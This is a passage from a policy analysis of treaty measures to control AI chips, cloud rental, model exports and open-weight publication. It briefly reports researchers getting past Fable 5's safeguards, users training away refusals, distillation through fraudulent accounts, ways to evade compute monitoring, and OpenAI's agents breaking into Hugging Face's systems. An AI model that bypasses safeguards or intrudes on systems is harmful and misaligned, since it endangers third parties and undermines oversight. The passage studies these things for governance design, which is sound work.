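The right limit therefore depends on the treaty's cap on training. Suppose members want any customer below the limit to need at least a year to reach the cap, even on the faster assumptions. For MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, the limit would be about 32 H100s, or 500,000 TPP, which is 1/24 of the US figure. For Aguirre's cap of 10^27, it would be 32,000 H100s, or about 500 million TPP, which is 42 times the US figure. BIS chose the US figure for another purpose, and a drafter should not copy it.

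A limit on computing power also doesn't depend on how long the customer rents. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day uses far less computing than one that rents 100 for a year, but only the first would exceed a limit of 12 million TPP. A treaty could add a second limit on the total operations a customer can perform in 12 months. For a cap of 10^24, members might set this limit at 10^23, which is about 70,000 hours of H100 time at 40 percent of peak performance, or one server with eight H100s running all year.

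Measuring access in TPP keeps the limit from loosening as chips improve. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four racks of the newer GB300 system, exceed the limit. A limit of 758 chips of any kind would now allow more than twice as much computing power. As with the threshold for chip sales, members might still have to lower the TPP limit as training methods improve.

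The Diffusion Rule instead counted the chips each customer received, and would have allowed up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The new limit is less than half of that, and it counts access to chips that the data centre already has. WilmerHale expects the new limit to affect more companies.

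### What cloud providers would have to check

Companies that rent out chips do most of the work of enforcing a cloud rule. Katten advises these operators to screen their customers' owners, ask what each customer intends to do, and keep a running total of computing power for each group of related customers. It also suggests contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit a customer or end the service. A treaty could sensibly require these measures, but many existing contracts would need changes, especially those with customers who resell capacity.

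The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chip sales to China conditional on customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reports would be a weak basis for a treaty, since a provider that reports a large customer may lose that customer to a competitor that doesn't report.

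A single provider also cannot see what its customer rents elsewhere. An outside company could rent 30 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers and stay below a limit of 32 at every one. Combining these chips in one training run would be hard, but developers are getting better at spreading runs across sites. Members could require every provider to give the treaty's technical body the names of its larger customers, their parent companies and the hours they rent, so that the body could add up the hours across providers.

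A company can hide its ownership by renting through a subsidiary or an agent, but it cannot use 10,000 chips without the cloud provider noticing. Without reading a customer's data, the provider can also calculate the most computing that customer could have done. Sixteen H100s running at full 8-bit speed for 30 days perform at most 8 × 10^22 operations, so a customer who rented only those chips for that time cannot have reached 10^24. Inspectors need to look closely only at customers who rent enough to break the cap.

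### Choosing between denial, licences and monitoring

MIRI's draft treaty lets outsiders rent monitored chips by default. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* add that members could, "if need be", ban outsiders from renting chips or from using models through an API.

| Option | What an outside company can rent | What members have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny access | Nothing | Who owns or controls each customer | Blocks harmless uses and sends customers to outside suppliers |
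| License above a limit | Small amounts freely, more with approval | Ownership, and how much each customer rents | Officials may refuse for political or commercial reasons |
| Allow under monitoring | Any amount, for permitted uses | What the chips are doing | Outside states get much of the benefit without joining |

Renting out computing power is safer than selling chips because the provider can cut the customer off and an outside state cannot stockpile rented computing power before a ban. Providers that monitor their customers' use can avoid much of the work of tracing parent companies, because the cap on training is the same for every customer.

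This safety has limits. A customer who trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them after the service ends, so inspectors have to detect a banned run while it is under way. The monitoring also covers only chips in member states. An outside state could rent out chips it bought before the ban, and members would have no right to inspect them.

An outside state can also rent chips for permitted work to free its own for dangerous training. Suppose it owns 100,000 H100s and uses 80,000 to answer users' questions and 20,000 to train models. If it rents 80,000 chips in member states to serve its users, it can train on all 100,000 of its own, which nobody inspects. With chips running at 40 percent of peak, this cuts the time it needs to reach 10^27 operations from four years to less than ten months. Inspectors at the rented data centres would see only permitted work. The US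 exemption for recommendation systems has the same weakness, since a Chinese company could move those systems abroad and free its chips at home.

Renting chips also considerably weakens the incentive to join, but does not remove it. Suppose an outside state can meet 15 percent of its needs through smuggling, and would meet all of them as a full member. It then gains 85 percent of V, the value of full access, by joining. If it can meet another 50 percent of its needs by renting, and renting is as good as owning, the gain falls to 35 percent. A government would probably value rented chips less than its own, because foreign inspectors monitor them and the supplier can cut off access. If it values them half as much, the gain from joining is 60 percent.

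Refusing to rent chips to outside states gives them the strongest incentive to join the agreement, as long as outside suppliers cannot replace the lost computing power. Warnings from Chinese AI companies since November suggest that losing rented chips would hurt them, though the US rule offers China no agreement that would restore access. A refusal would also deprive hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses in outside states of computing power that poses little danger. The World Trade Organization's services agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers, so a ban on importing outsiders' AI services would probably be easier to challenge under it than a refusal to rent chips to outsiders. Members of the AI agreement could try to defend either measure under the services agreement's exception for essential security interests.

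If the aim is containment, monitored renting is the better choice for most outside states. They own few advanced chips, so renting would free little hardware at home for training, and a state that can rent has less need to build up its own supply. If a state has a large fleet, members should also cap the total that its companies may rent. In the example above, a cap of 10,000 chips would let the state increase its training fleet from 20,000 to 30,000, instead of to 100,000. Members that mainly want to attract new parties could set a low cap for every outside state. Either kind of cap would require providers to check who owns their customers, which they would mostly not need to do under monitoring alone.

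## Treating trained models as products of controlled chips

Restrictions on chips and cloud services take effect before or during training. Once an outside company has a finished model, members can still keep competition fair by refusing to buy it or any service that runs on it. Members can also block exports of their own models to outside states, as weights or through an API. Refusing to buy outside models raises a problem that the members of the ozone treaty faced in 1993.

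### Goods made with CFCs

Electronics factories once used CFCs to clean circuit boards. The solvent evaporated, so a finished board contained none, whereas a refrigerator still had CFCs inside. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) needed separate rules for products because Article 1 excludes chemicals inside manufactured goods from its definition of a controlled substance. An AI treaty has a similar gap, since a ban on trade in chips does not cover what the chips produce, such as trained models.

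Article 4 required the parties to decide whether they could ban imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. They asked their technical panel to study the question. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the issue at regular intervals. The decision gives no reasons, but detection was an obvious obstacle, because a customs laboratory cannot tell which solvent a factory used if no CFC remains on the circuit board.

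A trained model is also a product of this kind, because its weights contain no part of the chips that computed them. But members would have far fewer models to check than circuit boards, which electronics factories made by the million, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Most of these companies sell access to a service, so members can demand records before letting a company into their markets and exclude it later. The 1993 finding is a stronger objection to the ban Trager and colleagues propose on goods whose supply chains involve AI.

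### What can prove how a model was trained

Different makes of chip round numbers slightly differently, so the same training program gives slightly different weights on each. There is no established way to work back from the finished weights to the chips. An inspector can estimate how much computing the training took, using a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

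A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For the many large models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula counts only those weights. The inspector can count the weights in the file but needs other evidence for the number of tokens.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a developer could get around it |
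|---|---|---|
| Purchase records and chip registries | Which chips the company had | Leave out smuggled or rented chips |
| Activity logs and electricity bills | When the chips were busy, and the most they could have done | Edit the logs, or label training as other work |
| Replaying saved training steps | That the recorded training leads to these weights | Hide earlier training, or forge the steps |
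| Inspectors or tamper-resistant logs at the data centre | Where the training took place and on which chips | Train a different model elsewhere |

Replay, often called proof of training or proof of learning, provides the strongest evidence of how a model was trained once training is over. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records the data used between checkpoints. An inspector then repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals and checks that each result is close to the next checkpoint.

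Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer faked 5 percent of them. An inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. For a run of 10^26 operations, checking 60 intervals takes 6 × 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s can perform in about 18 days. The inspector also has to confirm that the first checkpoint contains random numbers, because the developer could otherwise start from a model it had trained in secret.

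Replay is not yet reliable enough to support a trade ban on its own. Researchers have found ways to forge training records with less work than real training would take. Even a genuine record does not identify the hardware. A company could train on smuggled H100s, claim to have used Huawei chips, and pass a replay test that allows for rounding differences. It could also show inspectors one model and serve customers another, so inspectors would need to compare the approved weights with those on the company's servers.

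An import rule will be easier to enforce if it depends on whether anyone monitored the training rather than on who made the chips. This is also fairer to companies in member states, because a competitor that trains a huge model on Chinese chips undercuts them as much as one that uses smuggled American chips.

### A sample import rule

Suppose members adopt Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations, and require their own companies to use monitored data centres for any model above 10^26. A matching import rule could have four parts:

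1. Parties ban the import and commercial use of a covered model, and of any service that runs on it.
2. A model is covered if its training total exceeds 10^27 operations. It is also covered if the total exceeds 10^26 and at least 25 percent of those operations took place outside monitored data centres.
3. The training total includes the model's own training and that of every earlier model whose weights or collected answers the developer used. Each earlier model counts once.
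4. The supplier has to prove these figures with records that inspectors can check. A model without such records is covered.

A signed declaration should be enough for small models, since otherwise every small software company abroad would need an inspector. The table applies the rule to three invented cases.

| Case | Training total | Unmonitored share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside company trains a model from scratch on smuggled H100s | 3 × 10^26 | 100% | Banned |
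| An outside company licenses a member's monitored model (2 × 10^26) and trains it further on its own chips (4 × 10^25) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 17% | Allowed |
| An outside company trains a model on its own chips (2 × 10^25), using answers from a member's monitored model (5 × 10^26) | 5.2 × 10^26 | 4% | Allowed |

In the first case, the result would be the same if the company had used Huawei chips.

The second case is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The 25 percent limit lets the company add up to a third as many operations as the original model used. This creates a loophole for very large models. A company that starts with a monitored model of 6 × 10^26 operations could add almost 2 × 10^26 more, nearly twice the amount that would bring a new model under the rule. Members can close the loophole by also covering any model with more than 10^26 unmonitored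 operations.

Merged models need the same accounting. A developer can merge two related models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. Suppose it merges two fine-tuned versions of the model in the second case, each with 4 × 10^25 unmonitored operations of its own. With the shared original counted once, the total is 2.8 × 10^26 operations, of which 29 percent are unmonitored, so the rule bans the merged model. Counting the original twice would lower the unmonitored share to 17 percent, and the rule would no longer ban the model.

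The third case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The rule fails when the answers come from a member's model, because counting that model's training compute makes the unmonitored share tiny, while leaving it out puts the total below 10^26. Counting earlier models helps when the answers come from an unmonitored outside model, but the source is hard to prove because the answers are ordinary text and the web already contains a great deal of AI writing. Members that want to stop outsiders from distilling their models have to do so through the terms on which they supply API access.

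The rule is practical for companies that sell services and want access to members' markets. It does little about published weights, which anyone can download without dealing with a supplier. If a company's records are too weak to judge, members can certify its home country instead, as long as inspectors there can monitor large training runs.

### The US control on exporting weights

The January 2025 Diffusion Rule included a detailed example of the second measure, restricting the supply of members' own models. It added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the US export control list for the weights of the most advanced models. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take almost ten months to perform that many. King & Spalding, another law firm, confirms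 that the control excluded closed models trained with less computation and all open-weight models.

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security judged diversion to be an even greater risk with weights than with chips, since anyone who steals weights can copy them. Exporters of weights would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exemption applied. The main exemption covered companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could also have kept the weights in many other countries if they met strict security conditions.

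One condition required operators to monitor and limit the output of every system through which someone could reach the weights, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, users could have access only through a narrow, tested API. For a two-terabyte model, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second.

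The control also applied to some models that foreign companies trained abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, the US government treated a data centre as a factory and its controlled chips as major components. If a Brazilian company had used H100s in Brazil to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, US export law would have covered the weights, even if no American had worked on them. The company would have needed a licence or an exemption to send them to another country.

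This is the closest US law has come to treating a model as a product of controlled chips. The rule also covered foreign-made models that a developer had fine-tuned or compressed from a listed model, and unlike the sample import rule, it set no minimum share of computing. A separate condition allowed approved data centre operators to fine-tune a listed model outside the partner countries only if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. That is 20 percent of the combined total for training and fine-tuning, which is slightly stricter than the sample rule.

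BIS would have faced the same problem of proof. A foreign developer could claim to have used only Chinese chips, and BIS could not have disproved this by examining the weights. A treaty could avoid much of this problem by requiring each party to control the weights that its own companies hold. Members would then know which companies to check, and would not have to claim authority over a foreign company's model based on the chips used to train it.

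The control was never tested in practice. In May 2025 the official in charge of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, and companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the announcement of the planned rescission was itself legally a rule.

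Holland & Knight reports that when BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it removed both the export control on model weights (ECCN 4E091) and the foreign direct product rule that applied to them. Nobody knows whether requiring licences would have kept weights out of the countries the control targeted.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Diffusion Rule deliberately left API access unrestricted because people abroad could use a model while its weights stayed in a secure place. In June 2026 the US government took the opposite approach with two models that Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organizations working on cyber defence.

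- **12 June:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer.
- **26 June:** The department allowed a list of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. Their foreign employees could use it too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.
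- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A provider can therefore end API access within hours but cannot separate users by a characteristic it has never recorded. A treaty should use a test that providers can apply in advance, such as where a customer has its headquarters and who owns it. Providers would also need time to collect this information before a restriction begins. Mythos 5 may have been easier to restore because officials could approve a list of known organizations.

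Checking direct customers would still miss many users. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies build such models into their own tools, which may send requests to a restricted model automatically. Suppose a French software company uses a model from a member state to answer its customers' questions. If one of those customers is in an outside state, the model's provider sees only a request from France. The treaty would have to make the French company responsible for its own customers, as the November 2026 cloud rule does with customers who resell computing power.

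The legal basis was also improvised. According to S&P Global (2026), the department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the approval of other departments, and members of both parties criticized BIS's approach. The United States can restrict a particular model this way even without ECCN 4E091. But private letters would work poorly in a treaty, because other members could not tell which models they had to withhold.

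Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export, when a model answers a question, is the weights, the computation or the capability. A treaty can avoid this question by naming "access to a listed model" as a separate item. Hoefer also writes that a government can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, or only models that give an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere.

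Officials imposed controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the argument, replied that several weaker models could find the same ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 did little to stop an adversary from finding those vulnerabilities. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new safety filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

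The availability of other models matters even more if members want to use API access as an incentive. If other models give an outside state 80 percent of the value of a restricted one, the state loses only the remaining 20 percent when it is refused access, and its companies may become regular customers of the alternatives. Critics similarly said the June suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

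### Distillation through an API

US companies have complained since at least January 2025 that Chinese developers distil their models. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

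Distillation takes very little computing. Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens, and trains a model with 100 billion weights on them once:

6 × 100 billion × 32 billion = about 2 × 10^22 operations

That is one five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in ECCN 4E091. A cluster of 758 H100s, just over the US cloud limit, could do that much computing in about 18 hours. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, and training one takes far more computing. Distillation therefore shortens the later stages of development, while chip restrictions still matter for the earlier ones. Z.ai's recent delays, partly the result of US measures against distillation, suggest that distillation is valuable.

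Concern about distillation may have contributed to the June suspension. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China when it made its accusation of distillation, so a ban on API access for outside states would not stop distillation without better checks on who opens accounts. On Anthropic's figures, the accounts involved made fewer than 700 requests each on average, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Providers would have to look for accounts that share payment details or send similar questions, and warn each other about them. Members could require proof of identity only from customers who want large numbers of answers, as long as providers count linked accounts as one customer.

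If the aim is containment, members should refuse to send outside states the weights of any model above the agreed threshold. They can usually still allow API access with these checks, since the provider can withdraw it. If members mainly want to persuade states to join, they could also withhold API access to their newest models. The pressure would last only while those models were clearly better than anything the outside state could get elsewhere, so members would have to review which models they withhold with each major release.

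## Dealing with openly published model weights

An export ban works only if someone can refuse the transaction. When a developer posts a model's weights on a public website, anyone can download them without asking, so there is no importer to license or shipment to stop. Nobody can recall the model either, because anyone who has the file can copy it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A treaty has to apply either before publication or to the chips and services that people need to run the model afterwards.

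### How US and Chinese rules treat published weights

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights (ECCN 4E091) never applied to published ones. According to Caixin Global (2025), US officials judged that the economic and social benefits of advanced open models outweighed the threats. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, describes a second exemption for closed models that took less computing to train than the most advanced published model. Together with the fixed minimum, this gave a floating threshold:

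threshold for closed models = the larger of 10^26 operations and the training total of the most advanced published model

If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, US companies could have exported closed models up to that size without a licence. There is little point in restricting exports of a model that is no better than one anyone can download. But tying the limit to the largest published model let any developer in the world loosen the US control by publishing a large enough model.

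The formula also compared models by training compute, which is a poor guide to what they can do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, though it calls this figure speculative, and that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. If BIS had enforced the rule, Grok 4's weights would still have been controlled in January 2026, when anyone could download a model about as good. A treaty that borrows the floating threshold should compare models' results on agreed tests instead.

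China proposed its own controls on exporting model weights in October 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require companies to get a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, covering only large or top-ranked models that were also trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for sensitive information. Foreign customers could still use covered models through apps and online services.

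China's draft export controls would not cover technology that is already public, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) confirms. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in Chinese state media, equates with "immediate approval upon filing". Beijing would therefore learn of new releases without stopping many of them. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

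### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that a new open model matches, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

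| Source | Date of estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Tests during 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

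The May estimate is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on the Capabilities Index. Comparisons between individual models can give quite different results. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, more than eight months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored slightly higher.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so its October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

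AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later UK–US evaluation, reported by The Decoder, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models.

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open model in Epoch AI's October cyber ranking, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the general index in May, against 140.8 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. American companies keep their strongest models closed, and some Chinese companies may be starting to do the same. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

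### What a four-month lag leaves of an export ban

Suppose a member's model gains a new ability on the day members stop exporting models. If open models trail by four months, outside states can download a model with the same ability four months later. A three-year ban would then keep the ability from them for 4 of its 36 months (11 percent). With a seven-month lag, it would do so for 7 months (19 percent).

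A state barred from using closed models stops losing out on a fixed job, such as translating medical leaflets, once an open model is good enough. If it competes with other states in cyber operations, it stays four to seven months behind for as long as open models lag closed ones. AISI describes this period as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses, so the ban helps with containment. But it is a weak incentive to join the agreement, because a government that waits a few months gets a comparable model without accepting inspections.

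Limits on rented chips and distillation could lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, could slip to early 2027 or later. If the next open flagships all arrived six months late while closed models kept their pace, a four-month lag would grow to ten months, and the three-year ban would withhold a new ability for 28 percent of its term.

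### How many chips it takes to run a published model

Running a large model for many people takes a data centre. The estimate below is for a model with 2 trillion weights, slightly smaller than Kimi K3. It assumes that each weight takes up one byte and that the model uses 50 billion weights for each token.

The weights fill two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 chips to hold one copy, and four standard servers with 32 chips leave some room for users' conversations. Processing a token takes about two operations for each weight in use, or 100 billion. Chips that answer questions spend much of their time waiting for memory, so assume they reach a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed. Each H100 then handles about 2,000 tokens a second. With twice the average capacity to cover busy hours:

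chips needed = 2 × users × tokens per user per day ÷ (2,000 × 86,400)

| Use | Tokens per day | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model, running all day | 5.5 billion | 32 |
| 10 million people asking about 20 questions a day (40,000 tokens each) | 400 billion | 4,600 |
| 10 million people with AI agents working for them (2 million tokens each) | 20 trillion | 230,000 |

The true numbers could easily be three times higher or lower, since they depend on the model's design and how well the operator runs it. Even so, an outside state with 50,000 H100s could offer a good chatbot to 10 million people using about a tenth of its chips, but it could not give all of them agents that run heavy workloads. A chip restriction therefore still limits how much outside states can use a model that every state can download, and it will limit them more as people use AI for longer tasks.

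Restricting chips does much less to prevent misuse by a small group. AISI let each attempt at its simulated network attack use up to 100 million tokens, and 32 H100s could process about 55 attempts of that length a day. Developers can compress each weight to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. The compressed model fits on 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft would let residents keep outside monitored facilities. A group without chips could pay a hosting company to run the model. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at the developer's advertised prices.

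### The case for publishing weights, and the case against it

Open weights matter most to states and companies that cannot train such models themselves or afford closed ones. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 and estimates a cost of $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models always solved. Users can run an open model on their own servers, without sending data abroad, and adapt it to a local language. Outside researchers can examine it directly, which some safety research requires.

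An open model also cannot become unavailable overnight the way Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026, but users still depend on the developer for new versions. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that China's draft export controls create uncertainty about new versions for Indian businesses.

The case against publishing model weights is that publication is permanent. A developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and repair safeguards while a model is closed, but not after publishing its weights. Users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's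 model against organizations in 14 countries. The finding shows that criminals use open models, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

Defenders also use openly published models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since most hospitals can't use a new model at once the way a well-staffed technology company can.

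Poorer states benefit mostly from models that are good and cheap, which need not be the newest, while the worst dangers come from particular abilities that only the newest models have. A rule that delays the publication of models with those abilities would therefore deprive poorer states of much less than a ban on publishing all large models.

### Options for a publication rule

Each party would have a duty to stop its own developers from publishing models above a set threshold. A threshold based on training compute is easy to state, but one set at 10^26 operations would cover none of today's leading Chinese models, since ChinaTalk estimates that the largest used around 2 × 10^25. If the threshold were 2 trillion weights, developers could keep their models just below it. A rule covering the ten top-ranked models would always restrict some models, whether or not they were dangerous.

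Limits on publishing model weights fit the danger best when they depend on a model's tested abilities. Testers could train away a model's refusals, as a malicious user would, and parties could bar its publication if it then completes an agreed set of simulated attacks. In the United States, this rule could face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. That would probably mean published criteria, a short deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court.

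**Staged release.** A developer would first offer the model through an API, let outside experts test it, and publish the weights after a fixed period unless the experts found a specific danger. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, reviewing its security and warning organizations about weaknesses before it published the weights in August. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release. The waiting period is useful only until a developer outside the agreement publishes an equally capable model. If that happens after four months, the last two months of a six-month wait achieve nothing.

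**Limits on hosting and commercial use.** Members could ban cloud companies from hosting non-parties' covered models and businesses from selling services built on them. This is workable because the companies are easy to find. Z.ai, for instance, offers its models through Amazon's cloud. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States has so far chosen to limit government purchasing rather than impose a general ban. Limits on hosting and commercial use protect members' companies from unfair competition, but they do not stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

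Members could accept a gap in the restrictions by leaving published weights alone and restricting only chips and computing services. This option burdens poorer states the least and needs no new powers over publication. States outside the agreement would keep most of their incentive to join, because running AI agents for a whole economy takes so much hardware, but the option does almost nothing to prevent misuse by small groups.

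If the goal is to attract new members, accepting the gap is the best choice. If the goal is containment, members need the ability test and a short staged release. Either way, the treaty should exempt weights that are already public, because nobody can withdraw them. This exemption encourages developers to publish before the deadline, as ChinaTalk expects the Chinese draft to do. Parties could limit the rush by applying the duty provisionally from the day they sign.

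### Why one outside publisher can undo the restriction

An outside chip supplier can sell only as many chips as it makes, so the damage it does to a ban depends on its share of world output. A published model has no such limit, since one file can serve every state that has the hardware to run it:

best model available to outside states = the most capable model that anyone has published

Suppose ten states have developers that publish equally good models, and nine of those states join an agreement not to publish. Outside states lose nothing, because they can all use the tenth state's model. People in the nine member states can download it too. The agreement restricts access only once the last leading publisher takes part or its models fall behind.

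China is in that position today. Members could slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, but this may also give those developers more reason to publish their model weights. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, China cannot match American hardware and partly makes up for this by letting developers around the world improve its models. Chinese cities also offer subsidies and vouchers for computing power. Lawfare notes that US sanctions and export controls cannot reach this support.

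The United States would also have to change its rules, since its voluntary reviews of new models reportedly leave out open ones. China's draft would at least create a licensing system, which could enforce a publication duty if Beijing granted the automatic licence for open-source releases only to models that pass the agreed tests.

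## Offering chips to outside states that accept safeguards

The Montreal Protocol makes an exception to its trade bans for states that comply without joining. Under Article 4, paragraph 8, such a state must comply fully with the treaty's limits, observe the trade bans against other non-parties, and report the same data as parties do. A meeting of the parties decides whether it has done so.

In 1987 the exception covered only imports from such a state, and the parties extended it to exports in 1990. They applied it to Colombia in 1992, and Colombia joined at the end of 1993. So an exception doesn't always stop a state from joining, though one case shows little more than that.

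The exception makes a trade ban easier to defend as fair. A government may stay outside because its parliament won't ratify the agreement or because it dislikes the voting rules, and neither reason makes its data centres dangerous. If any state can get chips by accepting the same duties as members, members can answer the complaint that they are keeping a privilege for themselves.

It can also remove the reason to join. As before, V is the value of full access to members' chips, m a member's share of it, and C the cost of membership. Let a be the share that an outside state gets under an access agreement, and K the cost of the safeguards it accepts in return. Joining is the better choice only when

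m × V − C > a × V − K

Suppose a member gets full access, but its duties, including a cap on its own training, reduce its benefit by 40 percent of V. Joining then leaves a state with 60 percent of V. If an access agreement supplies 70 percent of the chips the state needs and its safeguards reduce the benefit by 10 percent of V, staying outside also leaves the state with 60 percent, so it has no reason to join. If its only alternative to joining were smuggling, and smuggling met 15 percent of its needs, it would gain 45 percent of V by joining.

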